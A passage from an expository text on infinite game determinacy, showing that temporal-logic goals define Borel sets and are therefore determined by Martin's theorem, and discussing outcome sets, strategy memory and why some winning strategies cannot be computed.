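The extra moves come from larger and larger infinite sets. Harvey Friedman had shown in 1971 that something like this is unavoidable, because any proof must repeatedly use the axiom of replacement, which set theorists need to build very large sets. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* gives a computer-checked proof that differs only slightly from Martin's.

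The players in these theorems alternate, but they don't have to. If one player would move twice in a row, we can insert a state between the two moves where the other player has only one move. *From local to global determinacy in concurrent graph games* (2021) states Martin's theorem directly for turn-based games on graphs.

Some sets that are not Borel are also determined, but for many natural families larger than the Borel sets, the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle whether every set in the family is determined. In *Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games*, Martin (2020) proves determinacy for several of these families by assuming that certain extremely large infinite sets exist.

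### Every temporal formula is determined

Every goal written with X, G, F and "until" defines a Borel set of plays. The proof is by induction on the formula, showing that for each part and each position k, the set of plays that satisfy that part at k is Borel.

- A basic property p depends only on the state at position k, so it defines a set that is both open and closed.
- "Not" and "or" correspond to complements and unions.
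- X φ holds at position k if φ holds at position k + 1.
- "φ until ψ" holds at position k if, for some j ≥ k, ψ holds at position j and φ holds at every position from k to j − 1. This is a countable union of finite intersections.

F and G are special cases of "until" and its negation. A coalition formula inside a larger formula is true or false at each state, so we can treat it like a basic property.

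By Martin's theorem, every such goal is determined in every turn-based game with perfect information, even one with infinitely many states. In a finite game we do not need the theorem, because these goals are regular.

The result extends to any number of players, because with perfect information we can treat a coalition C and its opponents as two players. So for every temporal goal φ,

⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true if and only if ⟨⟨N∖C⟩⟩¬φ is false.

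Alur and colleagues state the corresponding equivalence for arbitrary sets of plays in turn-based games. This is too general, because the game with 0s and 1s has undetermined sets even though it has only five states. The results they cite concern regular goals, which are enough for their logic.

For the empty coalition, every set is determined, Borel or not. If W does not contain all plays, all the players together can follow a play outside W.

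### What determinacy leaves open

Determinacy concerns the sets a coalition can force, not its exact outcome sets. In the game with 0s and 1s, player 1 can force the set of all plays beginning with 0. But this set is not an outcome set of player 1, because each of player 1's strategies also determines all of that player's later digits. Its complement is not an outcome set of player 2 either.

The warehouse gate shows that determinacy does not fix the exact sets, even indirectly. In both versions, for every set of results, either robot a can guarantee it or robot b can guarantee its complement. But robot a's exact sets depend on whether delegation works.

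In a turn-based game, we can also recover the exact sets from the sets that a coalition can force, but for a different reason. No outcome set of a coalition lies strictly inside another. If one contains another, both allow only the same move whenever a member moves, and both allow every move by an outsider, so they have the same histories. Since both are closed, they also have the same plays. The outcome sets are therefore exactly the smallest sets that the coalition can force.

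A theorem that one side has a winning strategy also may not show how complicated that strategy is. In *Automata for MSO over Infinite Trees with Quantification over Borel Sets*, Bojańczyk, Casares and colleagues (2026) compare Martin's theorem with the finite-memory theorem for regular goals. Martin's theorem covers many more goals, but the winning strategy may need infinite memory.

Bojańczyk and colleagues study games on an infinite binary tree in which each position has one of finitely many labels. The goal may depend both on which labels occur infinitely often and on whether the path through the tree lies in certain Borel sets. Martin's theorem implies that these games are determined. Bojańczyk and colleagues conjecture that finite memory is always enough and prove several special cases, but the general question remains open.

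Sometimes no computer program can carry out a winning strategy, even for an open goal. Fix a numbered list of all computer programs, and consider the following version of the game with 0s and 1s:

1. Player 1 picks a program by naming 1 exactly n times and then 0. Player 2's digits during this time do not matter.
2. Player 2's next digit is its answer.
3. Player 1 wins if program n, when run on the input n, eventually stops and outputs that answer. Otherwise player 2 wins.

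Player 2 has a winning strategy, which is to give an answer that differs from the program's output, or any answer if the program never stops. But no computer program can play a winning strategy for player 2. If one could, we could write another program that takes a number n, works out player 2's answer to n and outputs it. This new program has some number e on the list. If player 1 picks e, program e outputs player 2's answer and player 1 wins, which contradicts the assumption that player 2's strategy always wins.

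Soare analyses the general case, in which a program can recognise the positions where player 1 has already won. If player 1 can force a win, it has a strategy that a program can carry out. If player 2 can, it may need to know which programs eventually stop, which no program can decide in general. But for a regular goal on a finite graph, an algorithm can determine which side wins and construct a finite machine that plays the winning strategy.
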